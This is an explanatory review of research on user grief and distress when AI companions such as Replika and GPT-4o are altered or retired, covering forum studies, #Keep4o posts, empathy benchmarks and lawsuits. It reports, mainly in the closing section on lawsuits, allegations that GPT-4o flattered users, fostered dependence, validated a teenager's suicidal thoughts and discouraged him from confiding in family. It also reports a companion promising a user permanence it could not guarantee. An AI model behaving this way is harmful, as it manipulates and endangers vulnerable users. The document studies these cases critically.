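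The words people use for a loss also don't reliably show whether they think it is final. Some who wrote that a companion had died planned to "reincarnate" it on another service. Replika and Character.AI users both described companions as "lobotomized", and some who used the word were looking for a way to restore the companion.

Endings that users chose were less common in the posts, but they seemed to bring more closure, even when they hurt. One person set rules for leaving that banned a last message and any search for a replacement character. Another left a companion that had helped them realise they were transgender and given them the confidence to come out. Both knew who had decided and why, which users of an altered chatbot often don't. But people who manage to leave may also have been less dependent or more ready to go, so the choice itself may not explain the closure.

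### A loss that may not be final

The researcher Pauline Boss developed the idea of ambiguous loss. The clearest example is a family whose relative has gone missing. Mourning feels like giving up hope, but the family can't carry on as before. A chatbot user can be in a milder version of this position after an update.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues think this uncertainty helps explain the cycles of repair. They draw on a theory that people recover from grief by alternating between facing the loss and getting on with a changed life. A user who spends every evening trying to restore an old personality keeps facing the loss and has little time for anything else.

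Uncertainty about whether a companion will return probably makes grief last longer, but it can't be the whole explanation. Soulmate's users knew in advance that their app would close for good, and many still saw the ending as a death.

Some users remain unsure whether their companion has changed. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, found that updates and losses made up about 17 percent of the community's discussions. Among discussions of models, 22 percent described a personality drifting while the version stayed the same. These users may have been right, since OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times without renaming it, or they may have been reacting to ordinary variation between replies. A user usually can't tell which, so an unusually flat reply can seem like the beginning of a loss.

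### Losing the choice

*Reactance* is the urge to resist when someone threatens or takes away a freedom. The psychologist Jack Brehm set out the theory in 1966. It predicts that some people will object to losing GPT-4o because OpenAI removed the option, and will object more strongly if the change feels forced on them. Reactance is different from grief. Someone who used GPT-4o only to write advertising copy could feel reactance, and getting the choice back might satisfy them even if they then rarely used the old model.

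The first removal of GPT-4o is a good test of this because OpenAI gave no notice and initially offered no way to keep the model. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #Keep4o, made by 381 accounts from 6 to 14 August 2025.

Two researchers read every post and found that about 27 percent expressed attachment to the model and 13 percent expressed practical dependence on it. A looser category, for posts that treated the model as more than a tool, covered 33 percent, so the size of the attached group depends on the definition. Nearly half of the posts expressing practical dependence also expressed attachment. One person who used GPT-4o in a creative business called it a "partner" and described its sudden removal as a huge blow to the business.

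Lai then tested for reactance by searching the posts for terms from three lists. The first list covered lost choice, including "no option" and "forced". The second covered rights, including "democracy" and "consent", and the third covered grief, betrayal and attachment, including "soul" and "goodbye".

Talk of rights appeared in 27.7 percent of the posts that mentioned a lost choice and 14.9 percent of the others, a risk ratio of 1.85 with a plausible range (95 percent confidence interval) of 1.28 to 2.68. For posts that stated the loss of choice outright or described it as force, the ratio was 2.05, with a range of 1.42 to 2.97. These explicit posts were hardly more likely than others to contain the language of grief and attachment, with a ratio of 1.12 and a range of 0.64 to 1.96, which is compatible with no link.

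These results fit the theory of reactance, but three problems make them weak evidence for it:

- **Few posts.** The stronger ratio depends almost entirely on 31 posts that used the language of force, about half of which also talked about rights. Among 41 posts that stated the lost choice less forcefully, the rate was about 15 percent, the same as in the rest of the sample. Ten accounts wrote 28 percent of all the posts, so a few people's habits of speech could affect a result this small.
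- **Similar word lists.** "Removed without consent" counted as a sign of force, and "consent" counted as talk of rights. Even where the wording differs, it is hard to complain about losing a choice without sounding as though one had a right to it.
- **Missed posts.** The list for lost choice caught only about one in ten of the posts that human readers judged to mention it. Many posts in the comparison group therefore complained about a lost choice too, in words the list didn't include.

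A better test would give some users the option of keeping the old model and compare their reactions with those of users without that option. OpenAI nearly created those conditions when it restored GPT-4o only for paying customers, but Lai did not compare paying users with everyone else.

The study still suggests that the two theories explain different reactions. Attachment can explain why someone mourned GPT-4o, and reactance can help explain why that person, or someone with no attachment, demanded it back as a matter of principle. If so, a company that restored the choice could reduce the protest but do little for users who think the companion itself has changed.

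Lai and the MIT researchers disagree about how users see the relationship between companion and model. In the #Keep4o posts, Lai found that people consistently treated the two as inseparable. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one user wrote of their companion. Lai argues that this left protest as the only response, because a companion that exists only in GPT-4o can't move to another company's service. On the Reddit forums, the MIT researchers found that only a small minority saw companion and model as inseparable.

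The difference probably comes from where the researchers looked. People who think their companion can continue on another model have less reason to join a campaign to keep one model, so #Keep4o would mostly attract those who think the model is irreplaceable. Neither sample shows which view is more common among ChatGPT users.

### What the larger campaign asked for

The campaign continued long after August. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 original #Keep4o posts in 38 languages, made by 6,270 accounts on X between August 2025 and March 2026. A language model sorted the posts by subject, reasons and demands. About 92.8 percent were clear enough to analyse, and 22,879 included an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing a change to it.

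| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Its manner or the quality of its replies | 31% |
| Users' rights or fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personalised help and shared history | 11% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because a post could include two reasons. The relationship was the most common reason, but it appeared in well under half of these posts, so describing #Keep4o simply as a movement of people in love with a chatbot leaves out most of what its members wrote.

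Of the posts that cited GPT-4o's manner or the quality of its replies, 42 percent also cited trust or a relationship, as did 63 percent of those that cited personalised help or shared history. For these users, the way the chatbot talked and the help it gave were part of the relationship. This makes it harder for a company to separate customers who want a tool from those who want a companion, since someone may have become attached to GPT-4o by writing a novel with it.

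Of the posts that demanded more control over the choice of model, 50 percent made arguments about rights and only 11 percent mentioned trust or a relationship. Among posts that asked for GPT-4o to stay or return, each of these reasons appeared in about 25 percent. This resembles Lai's result in a much larger sample, but it has a similar weakness, because demanding a choice is nearly the same as appealing to the right to choose.

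Some posters were unhappy even while GPT-4o was still available. About a fifth of the posts that made a demand objected to changes in its behaviour, including the router that could send an emotional message to a different model. These posts most often argued that the alternatives were not equivalent, and next most often cited GPT-4o's manner. Being able to select GPT-4o did not satisfy these users if another model might answer.

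Posting reached its highest level around the final retirement in February 2026, above the August 2025 peak, even though the retirement had a firm date. OpenAI had already reversed one removal after an outcry, so campaigners had reason to think this one could be reversed too. If the MIT researchers are right about repair, the August restoration relieved people at the time but may have made the later ending harder to accept as final.

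The percentages in Wu's study are approximate. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model the posts were about, sorted them into categories. So far, Wu has checked its sorting of the reasons, but not the demands, against a human reader. That check used 200 posts, and agreement was moderate to good for the main categories. The accounts averaged almost ten posts each, so the percentages are shares of posts, not of people, and all the posts come from users who chose to write under a campaign's hashtag.

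### Why reactions differ between people

Language seems to affect how people express a loss. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from 8 and 9 August 2025, just after GPT-4o disappeared. Attachment appeared in 78 percent of the Japanese posts and 38 percent of the English ones. English speakers were more likely to joke, insult or criticise the company's decision.

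Naito explains this with a theory from cultural psychology that people in East Asia tend to define themselves through relationships more than people in the West do. The study didn't test that explanation. Over 90 percent of the posts came from X, which Japanese and English speakers may use differently. The language of a post also isn't proof of where its author lives. About a third of the English posts fell into a category for jokes, memes and other hard-to-classify posts, and people who joke about losing GPT-4o may still be sad about it. The comparison is good evidence that the Japanese and English posts differed, but only weak evidence that Japanese users felt the loss more.

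Differences between individuals may matter more. For *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), Pang, Wang and colleagues interviewed 30 people in a Chinese-language community who had romantic relationships with AI. They concluded that a companion intensifies the emotional state a person is already in, which could explain why some people feel better with one and others become more dependent. One woman, four months into her relationship, said she had feared for a time that the platform's rules would take her partner away. The companion had reassured her that nothing could end their love.

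A chatbot can't keep a promise like that, because the company decides whether it keeps running. If the amplifier idea is right, someone who is already afraid of abandonment would take more comfort from the promise and suffer more when the company broke it. The interviews are a reasonable source for this hypothesis but can't confirm it, because the researchers did not measure people's state of mind before their relationships began.

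### Were the new models colder?

These explanations all concern the user, but users complained about the chatbot, saying the newer models had lost GPT-4o's warmth and empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this by giving the same scripted messages to GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, a small model from the GPT-5 family.

A clinical psychologist wrote 14 scenarios, among them a recent bereavement, a teenager who self-harms and a lonely retiree who comes to depend on the chatbot. Each model went through every scenario five times, with ten user messages in each conversation. This produced 2,100 replies, which an AI judge scored from 1 to 10 on several measures:

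| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance, but the other two differences were not. GPT-5-mini was better at detecting when someone was in danger, but more likely to give advice that should come from a professional.

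Some alarming moments don't show up in the averages. When the 17-year-old in one scenario disclosed self-harm, GPT-4o's average score for recognising a crisis fell to 3.6 early in the conversation, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. With the retiree, GPT-4o's score fell from 10 to 4 by the eighth message, while GPT-5-mini's barely moved. GPT-4o did better in a scenario about panic attacks, scoring 9.68 for avoiding unsafe advice, compared with 7.64 for GPT-5-mini. A user who felt better understood by GPT-4o could have been talking to a model that was worse at noticing when they needed help.

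Keeman and Keeman suggest that users thought empathy had gone because GPT-4o's more varied replies included an occasional strikingly perceptive one, and people remember high points better than averages. Their own figures give this little support. GPT-4o's empathy scores varied only slightly more than GPT-5-mini's, and the large difference in variation was in their scores for recognising crises. The empathy scores of o4-mini varied most, yet it inspired no comparable campaign. The researchers attribute this to o4-mini being mainly a model for developers, but OpenAI also offered it in ChatGPT and retired it there alongside GPT-4o.

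The finding that empathy did not change also needs more caution than the paper's title suggests. Most seriously, the test didn't reproduce what users lost or what replaced it. It tested GPT-5-mini rather than the full GPT-5 that paying customers received in August 2025, or the GPT-5.2 that was the default when OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o. The researchers used the models through OpenAI's API, without ChatGPT's instructions or anyone's saved memories. They also told every model to "be warm", which could easily have reduced any difference in warmth.

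The scoring raises further doubts. Every model scored close to 9 out of 10, which left little room for a better one to stand out. No human experts checked the AI judge's scores, and the study's first author owns the company that sells the scoring tool. The empathy score covered whether a reply recognised and validated the user's feelings, but did not directly measure playfulness, affection or familiar phrasing, any of which a user might mean by warmth. The paper cites earlier research in which people rated GPT-4's replies as more empathetic than human ones, apparently because of flattery, emoji and generic reassurance. A newer model with less of that style could seem colder to a user and still get the same score.

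A second test found a change that users could well have noticed. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, scored 49 models on short conversations about subjects such as grief and loneliness. One measure was whether a model held back advice when it should. Between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, this score fell by 2.44 points out of 10, while the overall score fell by only 0.32.

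People often make the same complaint about each other when one wants to talk about a bad day and the other starts solving it. In the invented example of the man whose sister hung up on him, the new model offers to help him draft a message. The offer is kind and sensible, but he could still find it cold if he only wanted someone to listen.

GPT-5 could still hold back when told to. When Huang and colleagues instructed it to listen and not to solve the problem, its score rose by 3.46 points, which put it above GPT-4.1's usual level. So at least part of the change was in default behavior that a sentence of instructions could alter. The result is limited because AI systems played the users and judged the replies, and the judges agreed only weakly with human ratings in a separate check. The comparison also uses GPT-4.1 as its baseline, so it doesn't show how GPT-4o would have scored.

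The two tests are compatible, because a model can recognise a user's feelings as well as its predecessor did and still offer advice too quickly. OpenAI also seems to have accepted that GPT-5's manner needed work, since it promised a warmer personality within days of the launch. The complaint that the new model was colder probably described its style fairly in August 2025. Whether the complaint was still fair in February 2026, after several rounds of changes, is less clear.

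Neither test included people who missed GPT-4o. Researchers could ask these users to talk to GPT-4o and a newer model without telling them which was which. If the users could reliably identify GPT-4o, the AI judges would be failing to detect something that matters to users. If they couldn't, their sense of loss would come more from knowing that OpenAI had taken the model away than from the change in tone.

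## How much harm do abrupt changes do, and to whom?

The two largest studies of harm compared what people wrote on Reddit before and after companies changed their chatbots. Both found more distress afterwards, and one found that distress rose most when a change took away something users did with their companions. Neither study examined anyone's health, so we still don't know how much these changes harm users in general.

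### Replika and ChatGPT compared

De Freitas and his colleagues studied Replika's removal of erotic role-play in February 2023 and ChatGPT's move to GPT-5 in August 2025. They analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products, written in the 30 days before and after each change. They classified each post as positive, neutral or negative, identified its main emotion, and checked whether it explicitly expressed loss or mentioned mental health. They published the study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, and Boles gives its main figures in the Harvard Gazette.

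| | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts in the 30 days before | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts in the 30 days after | 38% | 33% |
| Mentions of mental health among posts expressing attachment-related loss | About 20% | About 15% |

The negative share rose by 25 percentage points for Replika and 13 for ChatGPT, perhaps because Replika's users had more to lose. In another study, which Harvard summarises, Replika users rated their companion as closer than any human relationship except one with a family member. Users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below their human relationships.

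But the companies also acted differently after the changes. Luka took about seven weeks to restore the old Replika, so its users went without it for the whole 30 days. OpenAI restored GPT-4o to paying customers within about a week, so subscribers could use it for most of the ChatGPT period. Some of the negative posts about ChatGPT may also have been about bad answers rather than losing a companion, because GPT-5's router failed for part of launch day. So we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the kind of product.

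The percentages are shares of posts, so they don't mean that 38 percent of Replika's users were unhappy. If a forum normally gets 1,000 posts a month, 130 of them negative, about 400 extra complaints in one month would raise the negative share to 38 percent. Those complaints could come from 400 people, or from 40 people who wrote ten each. Users who are content also have little reason to post about it.

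People who post on these forums also differ from other users. The Replika forum that Rocha studied had 79,000 members, equal to about 4 percent of the app's 2 million users in March 2023, and many members of any forum read without posting. De Freitas expects people who post there to react more strongly than the average person, perhaps because they have fewer friends offline.

The mental health figures cover an even narrower group, the posts that expressed attachment-related loss. If 100 of a forum's 1,000 posts did so, 20 percent of them would be 20 posts. The terms counted included "depressed", "suicide" and "can't cope". Someone could use those words about a new crisis, an old illness or another member they were worried about, and people on a companion forum mention depression in ordinary months too. Still, a company that makes an abrupt change should expect some users to write that they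 can't cope, even if nobody can predict how many.

### Thirty disruptions on 19 platforms

Two cases are too few to show which features of a change make it worse. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) therefore lists 30 disruptions between February 2023 and May 2026. The team started with 79 apps on Google Play that people could use for company, each with at least a million downloads, and searched the news for changes to them. They also searched separately for services that had already closed.

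The disruptions happened on 19 platforms. Sixteen were dedicated companion systems, including three mental health chatbots and a robot, and the other three were ChatGPT, Meta AI and Pi, an assistant made by the company Inflection. The researchers sorted the disruptions into six types:

| Type | What happened | Events | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal or termination | A companion, a model or a whole service disappeared | 11 | Soulmate's closure, GPT-4o's removal |
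| Model-level change | The companion stayed but ran on an altered model | 4 | ChatGPT's flattering update, PipSqueak 2 |
| Feature removal | One function disappeared | 1 | Replika's erotic role-play |
| Restriction on availability or persistence | Users could chat less or keep less of their history | 7 | Character.AI's limits on teenagers, a 14-day limit on visible history in the app Chai |
| Restriction on scope | Users could say or receive fewer kinds of thing | 5 | Character.AI's version for teenagers, ChatGPT's safety router |
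| Change of access | One way of reaching the companion disappeared | 2 | The companion app SpicyChat leaving Apple's App Store |

Safety or legal compliance was a reason for 15 of the disruptions, commercial or organisational trouble for 11, and ordinary product development for five. One disruption is counted in two of these groups. The researchers took the reasons from company announcements and news reports. They did not try to list every disruption, so the numbers don't show how common each type is.

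### The four risk dimensions

Changes of the same type can affect users very differently, so Do and colleagues also scored each event as high or low on four dimensions. They used only information that a company could have had by the time of the change.

| Dimension | An event scores high if | Events scoring high |
|---|---|---|
| Relational discontinuity | It removes or greatly restricts something that supported the relationship | 22 |
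| Population vulnerability | It directly affects a group known to be vulnerable, such as children | 9 |
| Communication deficit | Users did not learn in advance what would change, for whom and when | 20 |
| Transition-support deficit | The company offered no practical help, such as an export tool, legacy access or a refund | 22 |

Soulmate shows why the last two are separate. Its developer gave about a week's notice, which the researchers considered adequate communication, but offered users no help with the closure. Replika scored high on both because Luka neither warned users nor offered them practical help when it made the change.

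Relational discontinuity depends on what the company took away, whereas identity discontinuity depends on how users perceive the chatbot afterwards. The removal of GPT-4o scored high on relational discontinuity. ChatGPT's flattering update scored low because GPT-4o was still available and could do the same things. PipSqueak 2 also scored low, even though users complained about it.

Three of the four model-level changes scored low, so the study is better evidence about the effects of removing a model or restricting what users can do with it than about the effects of changing only its tone.

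### How the researchers estimated the effects

Do and colleagues could analyse 19 of the 30 events, those with a clear start date and enough Reddit activity. For each, they collected posts and comments from 90 days before the disruption to 14 days after it, about 7.1 million in all from 44 forums.

Classifiers then checked each post for signs of anxiety, stress, depression, suicidal expression and loneliness. Researchers had already trained these programs on Reddit forums about those subjects. For grief, Do and colleagues used a list of words common on bereavement forums to score each day's language separately for how positive and how emotionally intense it was.

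A simple comparison of the days before and after could mislead. If stressed posts had been increasing for months, the average would be higher after the disruption even if the disruption had no effect. The researchers therefore used an *interrupted time-series* method, which works out the earlier trend, extends it past the date of the disruption and measures how far the real posts depart from it. In simplified form:

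expected level of distress = usual level + earlier trend + movement in comparison forums + jump at the disruption + change in trend afterwards

The last two terms, which apply only after the disruption, are the effects the researchers wanted to estimate. The comparison forums were about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. If an election or a holiday made Reddit users more anxious in general, those forums would probably become more anxious too, and the researchers could account for that.

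The model estimated all 19 events together, so data from similar events informed the estimates for events with noisy data. The researchers could also test whether events that scored high on a risk dimension had bigger jumps than those that scored low, holding the other three dimensions equal.

### How large the effects were

For an event with average scores on the four dimensions, three kinds of distress rose at the disruption:

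| Kind of language | Change in the odds of a post containing it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal expression | +11.5% | −1.2% to +25.3% |
| Anxiety | +10.1% | +0.3% to +20.6% |
| Stress | +5.8% | +0.2% to +11.9% |

These changes are modest. If the classifier flagged 20 of every 1,000 posts on a forum as suicidal, raising the odds by 11.5 percent would make that about 22. On a forum with 10,000 posts a week, that would be about 20 more flagged posts a week, and several of the people who wrote them could still be in serious danger.

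The language of grief also became more intense, by 0.23 of a standard deviation, a measure of how much the daily scores normally varied. The intervals for grief and suicidal expression both include zero, so the data are compatible with no change in either. Do and colleagues reported both results because they used a different test, choosing a set of results in which they expected no more than 5 percent to point in the wrong direction. That rule is reasonable, but the average rise in suicidal language is still only probable. Depression and loneliness showed no reliable average jump.

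The risk dimensions made more difference. This table shows how much bigger the jump was for events that scored high on a dimension than for events that scored low:

| Dimension | Kind of language | Extra jump in the odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational discontinuity | Suicidal expression | 45.6% | 10.2% to 90.9% |
| Relational discontinuity | Loneliness | 35.2% | 2.7% to 77.4% |
| Relational discontinuity | Stress | 12.3% | −1.3% to 28.0% |
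| Relational discontinuity | Depression | 9.7% | −0.6% to 20.5% |
| Transition-support deficit | Loneliness | 49.2% | 7.2% to 108.0% |
| Transition-support deficit | Depression | 7.7% | −3.2% to 19.2% |

If a low-scoring change had no effect on the odds of suicidal language, the model would predict a rise of about 46 percent in those odds after a similar change that took away part of the relationship. The true difference could be anywhere from 10 to 91 percent, because 19 events are few for comparing four dimensions at once.

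The result for transition support is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that support prevents loneliness. Companies that offer an export tool may also be more careful in other ways, or their users may be less attached.

It is harder to explain why events with high relational discontinuity went with more positive grief language as well as more distress. People may use fond words when saying goodbye to a companion, but the interval for this result also includes zero.

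### How long the distress lasted

Some of the extra distress faded quickly. After events without transition support, the extra loneliness declined by about 3.8 percent a day, fast enough to disappear in ten or eleven days. At the estimated rates, the extra depression linked to relational discontinuity would disappear in about a week and the extra stress in about twelve days. The researchers found no reliable sign that the extra suicidal language faded in the same way.

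This doesn't necessarily mean people recovered. The study measured distress across forums, so the level would also fall if unhappy users left. In the Weibo study of Doubao's closure, accounts that stopped posting after the shutdown had used more relational language than those that continued. The forum study also stopped after 14 days, so it could not detect slower effects, such as a person gradually losing touch with the only people who understood the loss.

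### Poor communication and vulnerable groups

Poor communication made no reliable difference to any of the seven measures at the time of the disruption. Its only reliable link was with depression afterwards. The odds of depressed language grew by an extra 1.4 percent a day, which would raise them by about 20 percent over two weeks, but the interval for the daily change runs from a 0.2 percent fall to a 3.2 percent rise.

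A delayed effect is plausible. Replika's users spent two weeks speculating before Kuyda confirmed the filters, and uncertainty like that could wear people down without adding much to the first shock. But this is one imprecise result, which isn't enough on its own to base a policy on.

This also doesn't show that warning people is useless. Only ten of the 30 events had adequate communication, and the scoring counted Soulmate's week of notice the same as a much longer warning. The model used a single date for each event, so it couldn't separate the reaction to an announcement from the reaction to the change itself.

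Responses to events that affected vulnerable groups weren't reliably worse either, probably because of the method's limits. Moxie, the companion robot on the list, was for children aged five to ten, and children that age don't usually post on Reddit. The researchers also gave a high vulnerability score only when they could identify the vulnerable group in advance, so Replika's lonely adult users counted as general users, however much they depended on the app.

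### Which way the errors probably run

The study by Do and colleagues included a change only if they found evidence that users had objected, or if the change closed a service or cut users off from a companion completely. These criteria suit a study of disruptions, but they leave out updates that nobody minded. The average effect of all changes to chatbots is therefore likely to be smaller than the study's average.

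The same condition may have made the difference between events with high and low relational discontinuity look too small. All eight low-scoring events had to upset users to make the list, whereas a shutdown could make it without any recorded complaint. A fairer low-scoring group would include events that drew little or no complaint, and the high-scoring events would look worse by comparison.

The classifiers could cause an error in the opposite direction. In earlier tests they were right about 90 percent of the time, which still allows many false alarms when suicidal posts are rare. If 20 of 1,000 posts are truly suicidal and a classifier is wrong about one post in ten, it will catch 18 of the 20 and wrongly flag 98 others.

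False alarms matter mainly if they become more common after a change. That could happen here, because the classifiers work from short sequences of words and users often describe these changes as killings or deaths. A program trained on a forum about suicide could mistake a post accusing a company of murdering someone's companion for a suicidal one. Such posts would be most common after the changes that take the most away, so this error could account for part of the 46 percent.

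Both studies indicate that distress on the forums rises after disruptions that users notice, and probably rises more when the company removes part of the relationship. The exact percentages are much less certain than the direction.

### What other research adds

*Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, by Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues (2026), is a systematic review of research on people whose AI companions had changed or disappeared. They searched four databases in July 2026, found 977 different records, and kept the 14 studies that met rules set in advance.

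The studies describe crying, insomnia, confusion, depressive symptoms and the sense of talking to a stranger. Many users also felt unable to talk about the loss because other people wouldn't take it seriously. The reviewers concluded that disruptions are associated with distress, but that the evidence doesn't show they cause it. The reports of anxiety, addiction and withdrawal came largely from users' own accounts online, and none came from a clinical diagnosis.

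The evidence is thinner than one might expect from 14 studies. Three of them observed no disruption. The other 11 include an analysis of everyday glitches and a survey of 7,027 people in Germany, China, South Africa and the United States. In that survey, 35 percent reported missing their chatbot after several days, and the figure was 50 percent for social chatbots. Missing a chatbot may be unpleasant, but it is much less serious than illness.

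The reviewers rated 13 of the 14 studies as high quality, meaning that each was a good example of its kind. A careful interview study can get that rating even though it can't show how many users suffer, or whether they would have been unhappy anyway. The review covered only open-access papers, so it may have missed relevant research behind paywalls.

It did find that after a disruption, some people gradually spent more time with other people. The forum studies could easily miss this, because a study that counts only distress would include such a person's angry posts from the first week but not the good that the loss later did them.

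Losing a chatbot used for mental health support may carry an additional risk, because the user loses a form of help as well as a companion. In *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, Kelly, Moore and colleagues (2026) use the title term for the distress, grief or anxiety that may follow when such support suddenly ends or gets much worse. The term also covers reactions to "zombie AI", their name for a system that still runs but whose personality or responsiveness has changed substantially.

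Kelly and colleagues base their argument mainly on a comparison with therapy. Clients who agreed with their therapist to end treatment felt prepared and thought the ending natural, while those whose therapist ended it were less ready and more disappointed and worried. A company's decision to change a chatbot is usually more like an ending chosen by the therapist. But Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the two relationships differ, since a therapist has professional duties to the client and can negotiate the ending.

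They present these effects as possible risks that still need testing. They also warn that a symptom that returns after a chatbot disappears may not be a reaction to the loss. The person may have lost a useful support, the benefit may already have been wearing off, or the illness may have come back for another reason.

### The case for doubt

Sceptics have good reasons to distrust the stronger claims. Someone who writes that an update has left them depressed may be clinically depressed or having a bad week, and a classifier can't distinguish the two. Some critics doubt that chatbot addiction exists, because there is little evidence that supposed addicts suffer serious consequences in daily life.

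Studies that don't draw on Reddit also have sampling problems. Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025), in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, found that most research on relationships with chatbots used small convenience samples or self-selected current users. They cite a survey in which 88 percent of 145 Replika users called their chatbot a partner. That figure is unlikely to represent Replika's users as a whole, because the romantic option required a subscription and only about one user in eight was paying in March 2023.

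Researchers also disagree about what they are measuring. According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026), researchers often borrow their questionnaires about dependence from other fields or write their own, and these may fail to separate emotional dependence from practical dependence. In one survey the review covers, 76 percent of 1,000 chatbot users showed light to moderate dependence. If a questionnaire mixes emotional and practical dependence, someone who can't write a work email without ChatGPT might score about the same as someone who can't sleep without saying goodnight to it, though only the second person seems likely to grieve over a change of tone.

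Attachment and addiction are just as easy to confuse. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (2026) reviews research on problematic use of AI and finds that studies often apply ideas about addiction to what may be attachment. One study defines AI addiction partly as excessive attachment, which makes it hard to find out whether people can be very attached without being addicted. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (2026) also warns that words such as "attachment" and "dependence" refer to different processes in different studies. It rates the evidence from 16 of the 22 empirical studies it examined as relatively weak.

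These criticisms weaken claims about addiction more than claims about distress. Kelly and colleagues distinguish between grief (a reaction to a loss), dependence on a chatbot for support, and compulsive use that resembles an addiction. A person can grieve for a companion without being addicted to it. Butterworth's heartbreak over Lily Rose can count as a harm without a diagnosis, though whether he had a depressive illness would matter a great deal for his treatment.

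It is also unclear when grief over a chatbot becomes a disorder. The editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* (2026) suggests looking at how well someone adapts. It proposes that people who can't adjust to any break in one particular AI relationship may face lasting distress or trouble in daily life, beyond what their general dependence on AI would predict. This is a hypothesis for researchers to test, and doctors don't yet recognise such a condition.

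### Who seems most at risk

The forum studies can't link a post to its writer's circumstances, so the evidence about individuals is mostly indirect. It points first to people with little company apart from the chatbot. Alcívar Ponce and colleagues found that loneliness, isolation and traumatic past relationships often went together with attachment to an AI companion.

Ciriello, Gal and Turel (2026) surveyed 277 active companion users. Loneliness predicted how intimate people felt with their companion, but the link depended on their age and on how insecure they tended to be in relationships. Because the survey was done only once, it can't show whether loneliness led to the intimacy or the intimacy made people lonelier. One could infer that a lonely user who feels close to a chatbot may be harmed more by losing it, but the survey didn't measure what happened when anyone lost a companion.

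Heavy use is another likely sign of risk. The Soulmate users whom Banks surveyed spent an average of 16.8 hours a week with their companions, and one spent 84, so the people whose grief researchers have described in most detail were heavy users. But hours alone are a poor guide to risk, because someone can spend a whole evening on an adventure story and feel only annoyed when it ends.

Abrupt changes are probably most dangerous for people who are already unwell. Kelly and colleagues list suicidal thoughts, severe depression, substance use and a recent crisis as reasons to expect greater harm from an abrupt ending. They also list having few other sources of care, as can happen in rural areas or places with few clinicians. No study has yet measured how much each factor raises the risk, but extra caution is sensible because suddenly losing any source of support can be dangerous for these people.

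The harm also depends on what the company removes. A Replika user who only talked about films lost little when the company removed erotic role-play, while a user who had "married" a Replika lost a large part of the relationship. The results for relational discontinuity fit this, although they compare events rather than people.

There are good reasons to worry about how changes affect children and teenagers, but there is less evidence about them than about adults. Most of the studies in the systematic review excluded young people, and Do and colleagues' method was poorly suited to the youngest.

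Many of the people most at risk from a sudden change are also most at risk if the chatbot stays as it is. GPT-4o was poor at recognising when a teenager in a scripted conversation disclosed self-harm, and a real teenager in that position could have been among those most upset to lose the model.

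## Should a company withdraw a personality that some users depend on?

A company can be right to withdraw a chatbot's personality even when doing so causes grief, because the personality may have been harming the people who miss it, or someone else. The hardest case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI retired in February 2026 while some users were begging the company to keep it and bereaved families were suing over it.

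Some people think a company should withdraw a harmful personality as fast as it can. #Keep4o campaigners think adults should be able to keep a personality they chose. As a compromise, a company could keep the old version for a limited time and help users rely on it less during that time.

### The case for withdrawing it quickly

One argument for withdrawing GPT-4o is that it was a faulty product, like a car with bad brakes, which a carmaker would recall however fond its owners were of it. On this view, GPT-4o's popularity was no defence, since people tend to like a chatbot that agrees with them. In November 2025, an OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned", which roughly means that it did not reliably behave as it should, and expressed the hope that it "dies soon". The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o Community Press Release* (2026) quotes the post as an example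 of contempt for distressed users. It was a cruel thing to write to someone who was upset, but the families' lawsuits give serious support to the argument that GPT-4o was faulty.

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their lawyers, Edelson PC (2026), call it the first wrongful death suit against the company. The parents allege that GPT-4o made their son psychologically dependent on it, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Seven more suits followed in November, on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old, four of whom had died by suicide. Fortune (2025) reported the claim that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic.

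San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) brought 12 suits together on 3 February, ten days before GPT-4o's retirement. The lawyers' petition had covered the first eight, all of which blame GPT-4o. Five concern deaths, and three concern adults who survived what the lawyers call AI-related delusional disorder. The alleged defects include flattery, human-like mannerisms, memory of intimate details, and constant availability that could replace human company.

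Apart from the flattery, these are close to what GPT-4o's admirers valued. The suits also cover more than the flattering update of April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew within days. Adam Raine died two weeks before that update, so his parents' case concerns the ordinary GPT-4o, the model that #Keep4o campaigners wanted back.

The San Francisco proceedings had grown to 33 suits by 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service, which would shield the company from the stricter standards of product liability law. In April, a judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate federal suit about a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't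 be halted* (2026).

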